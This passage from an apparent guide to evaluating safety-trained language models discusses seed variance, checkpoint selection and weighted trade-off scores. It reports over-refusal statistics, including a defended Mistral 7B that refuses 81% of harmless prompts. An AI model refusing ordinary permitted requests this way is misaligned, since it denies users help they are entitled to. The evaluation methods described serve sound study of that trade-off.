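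To compare two recipes, the developer can train both with the same seeds and calculate the difference for each seed. Suppose one recipe's refusal rate is higher by 1, 6, 2, 9 and 2 points across five seeds. The average difference is 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 8.2. Because that includes zero, five seeds aren't quite enough to show a difference here. With only two seeds, the interval would usually be much wider, because the standard error is multiplied by 12.7 instead of 2.8.

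Lyu and Rahmani trained one policy with five seeds. On average, it refused 40.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and 85.0% of 655 toxic ones. They warn that these rates don't show whether the remaining answers were safe or helpful.

Results also vary between checkpoints of a single run, so the developer should test several, choose among them on one set of prompts and report results on another. If ten checkpoints all had a true refusal rate of 8% and their errors were unrelated, the lowest rate measured on 250 prompts would be about 5.4% by chance.

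### Single trade-off scores

Some papers combine safety and over-refusal into one number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a weighted mean in which lower is better:

$$T = \lambda \cdot \text{attack success rate} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}$$

They set λ to 0.5 and recommend 0.7 to 0.9 for high-risk uses such as healthcare, and 0.3 to 0.5 for tools such as coding assistants. In an invented example, Model A gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful prompts and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while Model B gives harmful answers to 12% of harmful prompts and refuses 10% of harmless ones.

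| Weight λ | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | B |
| 0.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 | B |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 11.6 | A |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 11.8 | A |

The winner changes at a λ of about 0.71, which is inside the range recommended for high-risk uses. At a λ of 0.9, a model that refuses everything would score 10 and also beat B.

The choice of benchmark implicitly weights the comparison. If A and B refused 5% and 2% of prompts on an easier test, A would win even with λ at 0.5.

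The same reversal occurs in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' own results for Mistral 7B. One existing defence cut attack success from 46% to 4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 14% to 81%. The original model scores better at λ = 0.5 and the defended model at λ = 0.8. Few people would want an assistant that refuses four out of five of these prompts.

A single score may help sort many candidates, but developers shouldn't use it to decide which model to release. It is better to set a limit on harmful answers before testing, discard the models that exceed it, and compare the rest on needless refusals and helpfulness. The developer would choose A with a limit of 10%, and probably B with a limit of 15%, as long as B is at least as helpful as A on ordinary requests.
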